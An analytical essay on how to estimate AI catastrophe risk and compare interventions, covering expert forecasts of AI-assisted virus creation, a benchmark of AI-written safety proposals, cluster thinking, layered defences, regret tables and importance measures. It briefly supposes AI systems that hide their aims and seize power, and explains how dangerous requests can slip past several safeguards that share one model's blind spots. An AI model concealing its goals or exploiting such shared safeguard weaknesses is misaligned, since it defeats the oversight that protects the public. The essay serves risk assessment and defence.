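That early result also allows a rough check on the conditional forecasts. If the experts were right about how the ability would affect the risk, people should now put the risk at around 1.5%. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the institute later asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists almost the same question about 2028, and their median answer was still 0.3%. The second panel was a different group of people, and some may not have known that AI had passed the test. But people may also react more strongly to a development when asked to imagine it than when it has already happened. That would make direct judgement less reliable, because at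 least one of the two worlds in any comparison is imaginary.

The experts also had a causal story to work from, because the question supplied most of one. In it, an AI system teaches someone with little training to make a virus, and that person still needs access to the AI and a supplier of DNA. The two halves of the package act at exactly those two points. The respondents still had to judge how many people would try, how many of them the police would catch, and whether a released virus would spread. The study is good evidence that experts can give a usable estimate without putting a number on every step, but it can't show how well they would do if nobody had told them which route to think about.

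### Ratings of mitigations and research proposals

Surveys can cover far more measures if they ask for ratings instead of probabilities. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 experts how effective and feasible various measures were. The three rated highest were reporting incidents and sharing security information, having outsiders audit a model before release, and assessing its risks before release.

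A ranking like this helps someone decide which measures to look at first, but a rating of "effective" doesn't show how much a measure reduces risk, so a government can't weigh it against a cost. It is also unclear what response the experts assumed, since each of the three measures only produces information that somebody must then act on to prevent harm. Two experts could both call audits effective even if one imagined a regulator blocking the release of any model that failed its audit, and the other imagined a company publishing the audit and releasing the model anyway.

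Risk assessment was among the favourites, which counts slightly against the direct approach. But a company can assess risks before a release without building an explicit risk model, so the ranking doesn't support SaferAI's programme in particular.

Funders of safety research face a harder version of the problem, because a research project is several steps further from any harm than an audit. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected judgements of this kind to test whether AI models could make them. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for safety research and recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience. Four of the researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

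At first, one researcher's preference between two proposals matched another's only 53% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Discussion did not improve overall agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement was clearly better than chance, at 68%, only where a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs where one researcher was strongly confident and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the label on these pairs 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with it 60% of the time, and most of the others were no better than chance.

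The figure of 77% is thus for the clearest cases, and the 53% is a better guide to what happens when a funder asks two qualified people to compare two ordinary proposals. It still doesn't mean that their opinions are worthless. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, that each judge picks it with probability q, and that the judges make their mistakes independently. Two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

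P(agreement) = q² + (1 − q)².

An agreement rate of 53% then corresponds to judges who are right about 62% of the time. A majority vote of eleven such judges would be right about 80% of the time. This is a good reason to ask a panel instead of one expert, and it requires no model of the risk. The calculation is optimistic, though, because researchers who have read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes, and adding more of them to a panel doesn't remove the mistakes they share.

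Researchers can also agree and all be wrong, and *TASTE* has no other way to check their judgements. Its labels are preferences, and nobody knows which of the proposed projects would lower the risk from AI. The researchers weren't asked about that anyway. They rated proposals on a scale from the typical output of a language model to the work of a full-time safety researcher. They had only about six minutes per proposal before the discussion, and one reader of the forum version objected that this was too little for a considered opinion. The low agreement is therefore weaker evidence against careful direct judgement than against quick direct judgement.

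The AI models had two faults that would matter if they replaced a human panel. Some changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. They also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, although the instructions told them not to focus on that. Fable 5 did better with more thinking, going from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

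### Auditing a judgement that has no steps

Critics of direct judgement say that nobody can audit it. A reader of Righetti's model can see, for example, that the 20% chance of a released virus starting an epidemic is the product of three estimates (16%, which Righetti rounds up). The first is a 40% chance that any known virus design could cause an epidemic. A reader who thinks 10% is more realistic can substitute it and find that the total risk falls to a quarter of what it was, but cannot adjust the experts' 0.4% in this way.

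But readers cannot check the 20%. Righetti based the estimates behind it largely on private conversations with experts, and withheld the details because a public discussion of which viruses could cause an epidemic might help an attacker. Readers have to trust this part of the model much as they would have to trust a panel. The written model is useful because it narrows what they have to take on trust, but the most important parameters often have the least public evidence.

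Direct forecasts can be audited in other ways. An auditor can look for contradictions. For example, a forecaster might give a higher risk if half of non-experts can make influenza virus with safeguards in place than if they can do so without safeguards, and offer no reason why the safeguards would backfire. An auditor can also check track records, but these are limited evidence because the questions that resolve soon differ from the ones that matter. The fifteen people in the later survey who had best predicted the results of a laboratory trial gave a median risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all respondents, but the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%.

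The spread among all 77 respondents was wider still. The median estimate was 0.3%, but Parry and colleagues report that a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or less and a quarter at 1% or more, a two-hundredfold difference. If a measure halved the risk, someone at the lower figure would expect it to prevent one such epidemic in 40,000 years, and someone at the higher figure one in 200 years. That difference could decide whether the measure is worth its cost.

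Critics add that direct forecasts don't show the source of such a disagreement. The low forecasters may believe that hardly anyone wants to cause an epidemic, that the laboratory work is too hard, or that governments would contain an outbreak. A funder would respond differently to each of these beliefs. When a survey for Righetti's report asked about separate steps, respondents split into two camps over whether a design capable of causing an epidemic exists at all. Part of the split came from a misunderstanding that would have gone unnoticed in a forecast of the total risk. Some people who were almost certain that such a design exists had pointed to past pandemic viruses, such as the one behind COVID-19, which would not necessarily cause a new pandemic today.

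This objection is sound against a panel that provides only numbers, but it is weaker if the judges talk to each other. The researchers in *TASTE* had no risk model, but Baig and colleagues found out why they disagreed by reading transcripts of their discussions. Sometimes the researchers held different views about how well a technique would work, and sometimes one of them had misread the proposal. In the later epidemic survey, respondents' answers moved much closer together after they learned the result of the trial and saw each other's forecasts. They may have learned something, or they may not have wanted to stand out, and we would need their reasons to know which. So the remedy for untraceable disagreement is to collect the judges' reasons, and a written model is one way to do that.

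Experts who give the same estimate may still disagree about which interventions work. Suppose two experts both put the risk at 0.4% with the full package in place. One thinks that DNA screening accounts for nearly all of the reduction in risk and that the safeguards on AI models are useless, and the other thinks the reverse. They would give opposite advice to a government that could afford only half of the package. The evaluator can uncover this disagreement without a causal model by asking each expert for the risk with screening alone and with AI safeguards alone.

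But the number of such questions grows quickly. Two measures have four possible combinations, and five have 32. The answers also go out of date when policy changes, for instance when a new screening rule takes effect, and the evaluator then has to ask the panel again. With an explicit model, the evaluator could change one parameter and recalculate. This advantage doesn't depend on how well experts judge, and it matters most to organisations that compare many measures over several years.

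### Whether an implicit model is enough

The most fundamental objection is that direct judgement still relies on a causal model. An expert who says that screening would lower the risk must have some idea of what attackers would do without it. That idea is a model of how the harm comes about, even if the expert has never written it down. Since evaluators rely on a model either way, the objection goes, they should use one that other people can see.

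The first half of this is nearly right. Judging an effect requires a belief about what would happen otherwise, which is a causal belief. But it need not include the steps between the intervention and its effect. Someone might know that a similar rule for another dangerous material cut thefts by a third, and expect about the same from DNA screening. This person assumes that the two cases are alike in whatever made the first rule work, but may not know what that was. It is fair to call this assumption an implicit model, as long as we don't treat it as an unwritten fault tree.

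Even if every judge has causal beliefs, it does not follow that every judge must write them down, because people can use knowledge that they can't spell out. An experienced employee of a DNA supplier may notice that something is wrong with a customer before being able to say what it is, and the supplier would be foolish to ignore the warning until the employee could explain it. The objector needs a further premise about what writing the beliefs down achieves.

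Writing down a causal model might make an expert's judgement more accurate, for instance by exposing beliefs that contradict each other. This needs to be tested by experiment, because the effect could go either way. An expert who has to fill in a table may notice a step they had overlooked, but they may also leave out whatever doesn't fit the table, including the knowledge they were consulted for.

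A better premise is that people who decide on behalf of others owe them reasons. A donor who funds a safety project on a hunch risks mostly their own money. A legislature that makes every DNA supplier screen its customers imposes costs on companies and delays on researchers, who can fairly ask how the law is supposed to prevent an epidemic and what would change its supporters' minds. Citing the median expert's estimate answers neither question. A few sentences on which orders the law would stop, and how easily attackers could get the DNA another way, would be enough to give critics something definite to dispute. The experts could still estimate the size of the effect as a whole.

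## The case for choosing interventions that help under many risk models

Evaluators have to trust the risk model or the forecasters they rely on, which is hard when experts disagree as widely as they do about the risk of an epidemic. Some evaluators conclude that they can't trust any single account of AI risk enough to choose interventions by it, so they prefer measures that would do some good whichever account is right.

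### Cluster thinking and the playbook

In GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014), Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator, argued against relying on single models. Sequence thinking means breaking a decision into questions, making a best guess at each, and accepting whatever follows, as in Carlsmith's premise chain. Cluster thinking means looking at the decision from several perspectives, such as a calculation, expert opinion and the track record of similar projects, and noting which option looks best from each. The thinker then weighs the perspectives by their robustness, roughly the chance that a conclusion would survive more information, and gives little weight to a shaky one even if it implies very large benefits.

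Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives each saves per dollar and then discounts for uncertainty. The discounts cut the vaccine estimate by 50% twice, leaving a quarter, and cut the space estimate by 95%, then 75%, 80% and 95%, leaving one part in 8,000. Space research still comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the vaccine estimate, which it easily could be because the number of future lives is so large. A cluster thinker does the same calculation but doesn't let it outweigh expert opinion and track records, which favour vaccines.

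Karnofsky's main worry about sequence thinking is that one bad number can ruin the result. For example, the economist Robin Hanson based his argument for cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them) on ten propositions, and gave each a probability of 50–80%. If the true probability of one were 1 in 100,000, his conclusion would be badly wrong. One bad probability could also ruin a chain of premises about AI risk, and any estimate of an intervention's effect based on it.

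In a comment on the GiveWell post, Robert Wiblin objected that limiting the weight of a perspective can make people ignore what matters most. Suppose the space charity already has full marks for potential impact and still loses to a rival. If astronomers then discovered that the universe is 10²² times larger than anyone thought, the charity's score couldn't rise, so the decision would stay the same. Wiblin conjectured that cluster thinkers make fewer mistakes, but make them where the most is at stake. That would be a serious fault in work on AI catastrophes, which people do because so much is at stake.

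Karnofsky replied that cluster thinking does not sacrifice the average outcome in this way, and pointed to cases where following a calculation is plainly irrational. A drunk person who calculates that jumping from a height would have enormous benefits should distrust the calculation. This is a good answer for strange actions with an obvious downside, but it is less help in choosing between a DNA screening law and better safeguards on AI models, because neither is strange and common sense doesn't favour either.

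Cluster thinking is also hard to audit. Another commenter, Helen Toner, noted that it can look just like rationalisation, where people who lose one argument produce another. Karnofsky agreed that the two are often hard to tell apart. Partly for this reason, the post recommends sequence thinking for exploring and discussing a question, and cluster thinking for the final choice. Karnofsky also thought the world needed more sequence thinking. So the argument supports building risk models, as long as the final choice doesn't rest on a single model.

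In 2023 Karnofsky took a similar attitude to AI, and proposed a "playbook", a collection of plays that are each worth trying, instead of a plan. People need a plan when they will fail by default and have to achieve several goals to succeed. Karnofsky's four plays were research on making AI systems do what people intend, standards and monitoring, an AI company that is both successful and careful, and information security. Karnofsky favours plays where even a little success helps and more success helps more, whether or not the other plays go well. For example, even if security at AI companies only delayed the theft of a powerful AI system by months, careful developers could use those months for safety work.

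The playbook rests on assumptions about how the risk works. If people could avoid a catastrophe only by succeeding at all four plays, a small success at one of them would be worth almost nothing. Karnofsky acknowledges this and says that those who think disaster is very likely by default will want something more like a plan. He also explains how a small improvement in each area would lower the risk. The playbook is therefore closer to a set of short causal stories than an alternative to causal models.

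Some plays could backfire. A company might pick a lenient auditor, pass a weak safety standard, and release a system that it would otherwise have held back. Standards might also slow down careful companies while careless ones overtake them. Karnofsky accepts that any plausible standard would be easy to game, but replies that even such standards change behaviour, and that careless companies may struggle to attract staff and customers. That may be true, but it is a claim about the size of two opposing effects, and having several plays does nothing to support it. Karnofsky considers helping an AI company the riskiest play, since outsiders can't be sure that its leaders will stay careful. (Karnofsky disclosed being married to the president of Anthropic.)

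### Broad and targeted measures

Choosing measures that could help in many ways reduces dependence on any particular risk model. *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013) distinguishes targeted attempts to improve the future, which aim at a specific effect such as preventing an asteroid strike, from broad ones. Broad attempts, such as better education for talented young people, rely on ripple effects that nobody can foresee in detail.

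*Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an entry in an online reference work on effective altruism, notes that this distinction combines the number of steps between a measure and its effect with the number of paths to that effect. Promoting peace could lower the risk of a catastrophe along many paths, each with many steps, while handing out bed nets saves lives along one short path. Only the number of paths makes a measure robust, because a measure with many paths can still work if some of them don't exist. Having many steps is a disadvantage, since the effect can fade at each one.

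The usual argument for broad measures is historical. The entry quotes Beckstead's example of someone in 1500 who reads about telephones in a novel and wants future people to have them. Drafting designs for a telephone would have been useless, but teaching or defending science might have helped. Brian Tomasik similarly imagines an altruist in 1800 who would almost certainly have guessed wrong about which specific issue would matter centuries later, but could have guessed that peace and good institutions would matter.

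The philosopher Toby Ord replies that these comparisons may mislead. Most existential risk today comes from technologies developed since the mid-twentieth century, so people can now work on those dangers directly, which people in 1500 could not do. Ord adds that broad measures already receive tens of thousands of times more funding than targeted ones, which suggests that extra money would go further if spent on targeted ones. His reply is convincing for measures such as DNA screening, which address a danger that biologists can already describe, but less so for dangers from AI systems that nobody has built yet.

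Broad measures may also speed up the technology that causes the danger. Better science education produces more AI researchers, and most of them will not work on safety. Beckstead distinguishes actions that speed the world along its existing path from those that change the path. It is unclear whether the total risk would rise or fall if an action brought dangerous AI and the defences against it forward by the same amount. An advocate of broad measures could respond by favouring those that improve judgement, such as better political institutions. But the evaluator then has to work out which measures do that without also speeding up AI.

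80,000 Hours' *Nick Beckstead on how to spend billions of dollars preventing human extinction* (2017) directs readers to a calculator for working out whether it is better to speed up growth or slow it down. Such a calculator is a small explicit model, and for some broad measures, even whether they help or harm depends on the inputs. Beckstead conceded in 2013 that no one knew how far the ripple effects of ordinary actions extend, or how positive they are.

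### Layers of defence

Another way to prepare for many risks is to strengthen defences that any catastrophe would have to get past. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets some people survive and rebuild. The probability that a given risk causes extinction is

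p = c × g × e,

where c is the probability that it gets past prevention, g the probability that it then gets past response, and e the probability that it then gets past resilience.

Suppose these probabilities are 50%, 20% and 10%, so that p is 1%. Lowering c by five percentage points would reduce p to 0.9%, while lowering e by the same amount would halve p to 0.5%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise planners to look for the layer whose probability they can halve the most times. As planners use up the cheap improvements in one layer, the others become better value, so a planner with a large budget should usually spend on all three, though a small budget may run out before that point.

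Strengthening a layer can also protect against risks that nobody has thought of. Hospitals that can treat many patients at once help whether a virus comes from nature, a laboratory accident or an attacker guided by AI. But the formula is still a premise chain with three links, and which layer to strengthen depends on the risk. If a large asteroid struck the Earth, g would be close to 100% and hard to reduce, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend on prevention and resilience instead. They also note that an enemy trying to kill everyone could anticipate people's plans for survival. If the enemy were an AI system, money spent on shelters might be wasted.

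The layers may also share a weakness. The formula allows for this, because g and e are conditional on the earlier layers having failed, but an evaluator who tests each layer separately and multiplies the results will get the wrong answer. Suppose an AI company has three safeguards against dangerous requests: a filter on what users ask, a check on the system's answers, and a monitor that closes suspicious accounts. Each one misses 10% of dangerous cases. If the failures were unrelated, all three would fail in one case in 1,000. But if all three use the same AI model to recognise danger, and that model misses the same 5% of dangerous cases in every safeguard, all three fail in slightly more than 5% of cases, about fifty times as often as the evaluator estimated.

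| | If failures are unrelated | If 5% of cases fool all three |
|---|---|---|
| The filter fails | 10% | 10% |
| The check on answers fails, given that the filter failed | 10% | 53% |
| The account monitor fails, given that both others failed | 10% | 95% |
| All three fail | 0.1% | 5% |

Making one safeguard better at ordinary cases would hardly help here. Switching one safeguard to a different AI model that missed an unrelated 10% of cases would cut the total miss rate from about 5% to about 0.5%. The company can only discover this by asking how each safeguard works and what could defeat several at once, which means doing some causal modelling.

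Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they left out interactions between layers, such as how travel restrictions during a pandemic could slow research on a treatment. But they also recommend working on conditions that weaken several layers together, such as bad global governance. This is a sensible way to address shared weaknesses, but planners must first identify them.

### Choosing by regret

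The approaches so far leave the evaluator to judge whether a measure does well enough under enough models. Robust decision making is a more formal method, developed for problems where people can't agree on what the future will be like. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) presents it as an alternative to planning for a single best estimate of the future. Analysts run candidate policies through computer models thousands or millions of times, changing the assumptions each time, to find the conditions under which each policy fails. They then look for a policy that performs acceptably across a wide range of futures, or redesign one so that it does.

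Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, warns that the search for predictions can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous. One reason, which Lempert gives in a passage quoted in the lecture slides *Robust decision-making* (2025), is that relying on predictions draws attention to whatever people can predict, which may not be where the solution is. Touzet and colleagues make nearly the same complaint about analysts who quantify what is easy to measure, but they propose a better model of the risk, while Lempert proposes that analysts stop looking for the best model.

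Analysts often measure robustness by regret, which the slides define as the loss from choosing incorrectly. Under a given risk model, an intervention's regret is the effect of the best available intervention minus its own effect. A cautious evaluator can choose the intervention whose largest regret across the risk models is smallest.

Suppose an evaluator is considering three models of an AI catastrophe. In the misuse model, someone makes a dangerous virus with coaching from an AI. In the takeover model, AI systems hide their aims and seize power. In the accident model, AI systems that run essential services fail together. The evaluator can fund one of three measures: DNA screening, tools that detect misbehaviour in AI systems, or a legal power to suspend AI systems in an emergency. The table gives invented figures for how many percentage points each measure would cut from the probability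 of a catastrophe, with the regret in brackets.

| | Misuse model | Takeover model | Accident model | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening | 1.0 (0) | 0 (1.2) | 0 (0.5) | 1.2 |
| Detection tools | 0.1 (0.9) | 1.2 (0) | 0.5 (0) | 0.9 |
| Power to suspend AI systems | 0.6 (0.4) | 0.7 (0.5) | 0.4 (0.1) | 0.5 |

The power to suspend AI systems has the smallest worst-case regret across the models, although it is not the best measure under any one of them. An evaluator who believed in only one model would therefore choose a different measure.

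An evaluator willing to assign probabilities to the models might choose differently. If all three are equally likely, detection tools have the largest average effect, at 0.60 points, against 0.57 for the power to suspend and 0.33 for screening. If the misuse model gets more than 37.5% and the other two share the rest equally, the power to suspend has the largest average effect, and above about 58% screening does. Choosing by regret doesn't require these probabilities, which is useful if nobody can defend them.

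But the evaluator still needed three risk models to fill in the table. To enter a zero for screening under the takeover model, someone had to know that AI systems could seize power without ordering DNA. Experts could estimate the nine figures directly, but they would need to know which risk model to assume for each one. Robust decision making uses several models, which reduces the need to fully trust any one of them. It is the most formal version of the third position and requires the most modelling.

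The choice also depends on which models the evaluator includes. Suppose a colleague adds an abuse model, in which a government uses AI to seize power and suspends its opponents' AI systems. In this model, the power to suspend raises the risk by 1.0 points, detection tools lower it by 0.1, and screening has no effect. The largest regret of the power to suspend rises to 1.1, so detection tools, still at 0.9, replace it as the robust choice.

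An option that the evaluator rejects can still change which of the others is chosen. For example, a ban on AI systems that can discuss biology could be added to the options compared under the first three models. Suppose it lowers the risk by 1.9 points under the misuse model and raises it by 0.1 under each of the other two. The ban's largest regret is 1.3, so the evaluator rejects it. But the ban is the best option under the misuse model, so adding it raises the regret of the other measures under that model. The largest regret of the power to suspend rises to 1.3, while that of screening stays at 1.2. The evaluator should now choose screening, although neither measure works any better or worse than before. This is a good reason not to apply the rule mechanically.

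Lempert and colleagues reasonably reply that analysts use the method to improve policies as well as to choose among them. Once the abuse model has exposed a weakness, legislators could require a court to approve each suspension. They could also take only the low-regret steps now and decide in advance which warning signs would lead them to do more. This makes the method much more useful than a single table, but it helps only with dangers that someone has put into a model. For example, if no model includes a government, even a million runs that vary the speed of AI progress won't reveal the risk of government abuse.

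Karnofsky responds to the problem of unlisted dangers by arguing that expert opinion and ordinary moral rules often indicate which conclusion the missing arguments would support. The GiveWell post supports this claim mostly with general experience. It is uncertain how well the claim applies to AI, because experts have little experience of AI catastrophes.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

The table includes the full effect of detection tools, as if researchers were certain to build them, but nobody knows how hard that is. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*, by Owen Cotton-Barratt, offers a way to estimate the chance of success without listing the steps researchers would have to complete.

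The method assumes that researchers solve a problem once total spending reaches some threshold, and get nothing before then. The evaluator doesn't know the threshold even to the nearest factor of ten. A simple way to represent this ignorance is to treat every doubling of total spending as equally likely to reach it, between a lowest plausible threshold x and a highest one y. Before any work starts, the chance of success by the time spending reaches z is

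log(z/x) ÷ log(y/x).

If researchers have already spent z without success, the evaluator rules out every threshold below z. Suppose they have spent $100 million on detection tools, and the evaluator sees a 50% chance that a total of $10 billion would be enough. The chance that another $100 million solves the problem is then 0.5 × log(2) ÷ log(100), or about 7.5%. If the evaluator instead thinks a 50% chance would take a total of $100 billion, the result is 5%. Raising the upper limit tenfold lowers the result by only a third. The result would be much more sensitive to a single best guess of the threshold. Someone convinced the threshold was $150 million would expect the extra money to solve the problem for certain, while someone convinced it was $250 million would expect it to achieve nothing.

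Cotton-Barratt extends this to the value of research that others are also funding, and arrives at a rough formula:

benefit per extra dollar = p × B ÷ (R × log(y/z)),

where p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y, B is the yearly benefit of a solution, R is current yearly spending, and the logarithm is natural. For nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt takes a 50% chance of success within 100 times the spending so far, a benefit of $1,000 billion a year and spending of $5 billion a year. The result is about $22 of benefit for every dollar. Because difficulty enters through a logarithm, errors about it matter less than errors about the benefit or about how much others spend.

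The method suits one-off problems that researchers might plausibly solve soon, which *Make your own cost-effectiveness Fermi estimates for one-off problems* suggests means within the next decade or two. It works badly if part of the task has a known minimum cost, or if partial progress is valuable, as it probably would be for detection tools. The method also treats failure only as evidence that the problem is hard. Wu's *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* models researchers who can't tell whether they failed because the problem is hard or because their idea was bad. They do best by alternating between new approaches and old ones. A funder who has seen one approach fail should therefore be slow to conclude that the problem is hopeless.

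For safety research, B is the harder quantity to estimate. People can get some idea of the benefit of fusion from what they pay for energy. The benefit of detection tools is how much they would lower the risk of a catastrophe, which is what the evaluator is trying to find out. The method gives the chance that the research succeeds, but the evaluator still needs a risk model or a direct judgement to estimate the effect of success. Both affect the ranking. With a 7.5% chance of success, the expected effect of detection tools under the takeover model falls from 1.2 points to 0.09, and the power to suspend AI systems would be better under all three models.

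### What robustness can show about direction, ranking and size

Comparing several models is most useful for finding out whether a measure raises or lowers the risk. If a measure lowers the risk under every plausible model, an evaluator can support it without deciding which model is right. Detection tools lower the risk under all four models in the example. The power to suspend lowers it under the first three but not under the abuse model, so an evaluator who takes that model seriously would need to know how likely it is, or add a safeguard against abuse.

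Ranking two measures is simple if one does at least as well as the other under every model. Otherwise the ranking depends on the decision rule, as when ranking by average put detection tools first and ranking by regret put the power to suspend first. A funder can use regret to find the safer measure, but that measure may not lower the risk most.

At best, this approach gives a range for how much an intervention reduces risk. The power to suspend lowers the risk by between 0.4 and 0.7 points under the first three models, and even that range requires quantitative models. A regulator checking whether the remaining risk is below a legal limit could use such a range only if the risk were below the limit under the most pessimistic model or above it under the most optimistic one.

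## How an intervention's effect depends on the structure of the risk

How much of a risk model an evaluator has to write down depends partly on how failures combine to cause a catastrophe. If a catastrophe requires several failures, an evaluator can often compare two measures without estimating how likely most of those failures are, but if any one failure is enough, the comparison usually requires knowing how likely each one is.

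### Steps that must all happen

In a premise chain, the probability of the catastrophe is a product:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ,

where each p is the probability of one step given the earlier ones. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues used three factors for their layers of defence, but *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) points out that the mathematics allows any number.

If a measure cuts any one of these probabilities by a share r, the total falls to (1 − r) × P, so halving any step halves the risk. The entry on layers of defence at the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, uses the same rule. A funder who knows that one measure halves the probability of a step and another cuts that of a different step by 30% should expect the first to reduce the risk more, even without knowing the probabilities themselves. Carlsmith's low-end and high-end inputs gave totals from about 0.1%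 to 40%. Halving one step would lower the total by 0.05 percentage points at the low end and 20 points at the high end, in both cases more than the 30% cut would.

Given r, calculating the absolute reduction in risk, r × P, requires only the total risk, P. A direct forecast can supply P, so someone can calculate the effect without estimating the individual steps. They do have to know that the catastrophe can't happen without the step the intervention targets, which is a claim about the structure of the risk.

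The calculation changes if the evaluator knows only how many percentage points a measure takes off a step's probability. Each point lowers the total risk by P ÷ p points, where P is the total risk and p is the step's original probability. With Carlsmith's numbers, taking ten points off a premise at 0.40 lowers the risk by about 1.3 points, while taking ten off the premise at 0.95 lowers it by about 0.5. The first reduction is larger because ten points is a quarter of 0.40 but only about a tenth of 0.95. To rank two such measures, the evaluator needs the probabilities of the two steps they affect, but not those of the other four.

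All this assumes that the measure does not change the other conditional probabilities, which may be false if it mostly stops the least dangerous cases. Suppose 100 people try to order the DNA of a dangerous virus. Eighty are amateurs, who each have a 5% chance of making the virus once they have the DNA, and twenty are trained virologists, who each have a 50% chance. Without screening, the expected number of successes is 14. A screen that stops every amateur and no virologist cuts the number who get the DNA by 80%, but the expected number of successes falls only to 10, or by 29%, because the people who still get the DNA are much more likely to succeed at the next step. An evaluator can avoid overestimating the screen's effect in this way without estimating every probability in the chain, but has to ask whom the screen would stop.

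### Separate routes to the same harm

Carlsmith's chain describes only one way for AI to cause a catastrophe, so halving one of its premises halves only that part of the risk. Suppose there are two independent routes to a catastrophe, misuse with a probability of 4% and an accident with a probability of 1%. The total is

1 − (0.96 × 0.99) = 4.96%.

Halving the probability of the misuse route lowers the total risk to 2.98%, a cut of about 40%, while halving that of the accident route lowers it only to 4.48%, a cut of about 10%. The first measure therefore reduces the total four times as much as the second, and an evaluator can't tell which measure is more effective without knowing which route is likelier.

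Rough knowledge of the routes' relative sizes may be enough. The evaluator only has to know which route is larger if both measures cut their routes by the same share, but the ratio between the routes matters if the shares differ. In this example, closing the accident route would do as much good as cutting the misuse route by 24%. Even a rough ratio may be hard to get, since Jackson and colleagues note that researchers have few methods for assigning probabilities to catastrophic AI scenarios or comparing their importance. The case for explicit modelling is much stronger with two routes than with a single chain.

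When the routes to harm are separate, an intervention's effect is easier to work with in percentage points than as a proportion. Reducing the risk from the misuse route by one point lowers total risk by 0.99 points, and the same reduction in the accident route lowers it by 0.96. An evaluator who knows the effects in points can therefore nearly ignore the rest of the model.

The same is true of routes that nobody has listed. Suppose the evaluator has overlooked a third route, an AI takeover with a probability of 5%, which brings the total to 9.7%. Halving the misuse route now cuts the total by only 19% instead of 40%, but the reduction in percentage points barely changes, from 1.98 to 1.88. So a model that covers only some of the risk, like SaferAI's cyber models, could still estimate well how many percentage points a measure removes, but not what share of all AI risk it removes or whether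 the remaining risk is below a limit.

This no longer holds if blocking one route pushes attackers towards another. If half of the attacks that a measure prevents on one route succeed by another route instead, the measure reduces risk by about half as much, and an evaluator who left out the other route wouldn't notice.

The approximation also fails when the individual risks are high. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, consider a world with a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because it makes the chance of surviving both 3.6% rather than 3.2%. In their first experiment, 783 members of the public each divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent risks. Although participants saw how likely each disaster was and how much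 the money would reduce that likelihood, they spread the money too evenly, giving too little extra to the disasters that people were least likely to survive. The pattern persisted in later experiments that emphasised the chances of survival.

These participants had all the numbers but combined them incorrectly, which is a good reason to do the arithmetic on paper. The mistake would matter little in the example of misuse and accidents, though. Elga agreed with a commenter that when the chance of surviving each risk is above 90%, these baseline chances only modestly affect the value of a given improvement.

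Routes can also share a step. If both misuse and takeover require someone to steal an AI model from its developer, halving the chance of theft halves the risk from both, whatever their relative sizes. Touzet and colleagues use the term "bottleneck analysis" for finding the points in a causal chain where an intervention would best disrupt the whole process. If every route shares a step, an evaluator doesn't need to know how likely each route is, but must understand the routes well enough to be sure they share it.

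### When one safeguard is enough, and when all are necessary

Suppose an AI company has two safeguards, each of which fails 20% of the time, independently of the other. If either one is enough to prevent harm, harm occurs only when both fail, which happens 4% of the time. If both are needed, harm occurs when at least one fails, which happens 36% of the time.

Halving one safeguard's failure rate cuts overall failure from 4% to 2% where either safeguard is enough, and from 36% to 28% where both are necessary. The relative cut is larger in the first case (50% against 22%), but the absolute cut is larger in the second (8 percentage points against 2). Readers therefore learn little about the effect on harm from a statement that the company has halved a safeguard's failure rate, unless they also know how the safeguards combine.

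The structure also affects which safeguard to improve. In the next example, one safeguard fails 10% of the time and the other 30%.

| | Overall failure if either safeguard is enough | Overall failure if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | 3% | 37% |
| The better safeguard improves from 10% to 5% | 1.5% | 33.5% |
| The worse safeguard improves from 30% to 25% | 2.5% | 32.5% |

Cutting a safeguard's failure rate by five points does more good on the better safeguard if either one is enough, and on the worse safeguard if both are necessary. Rausand derives the general rule for two independent components in *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides on reliability. The rule assumes that a point of improvement is equally easy to get from either safeguard, but cutting a failure rate from 10% to 5% may be much harder than cutting one from 30% to 25%.

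These figures assume that the safeguards fail independently, but safeguards can share a weakness, as in the earlier example of three built on the same AI model. Suppose a company's safeguards all fail in the same 10% of cases, and any one of them is enough to prevent harm. Another safeguard that also fails in those cases would prevent no more harm, but one that fails half the time for unrelated reasons would cut the overall failure rate from 10% to 5%.

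For this reason, Dung and Mai (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that researchers should often favour safety techniques that fail in different circumstances, even if those techniques are less reliable. They assessed seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended against seven conditions under which they might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share the same weaknesses. The analysis was theoretical, so it doesn't show how often the techniques would fail together in practice.

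### Importance measures from nuclear engineering

Nuclear engineers have long ranked the parts of a fault tree by what they call importance measures. The Birnbaum importance of an event is

total risk if the event is certain − total risk if the event is impossible.

If the events are independent, this is also how much the total changes per point of change in the event's probability. In a chain, it equals P ÷ p, the figure used above for Carlsmith's premises.

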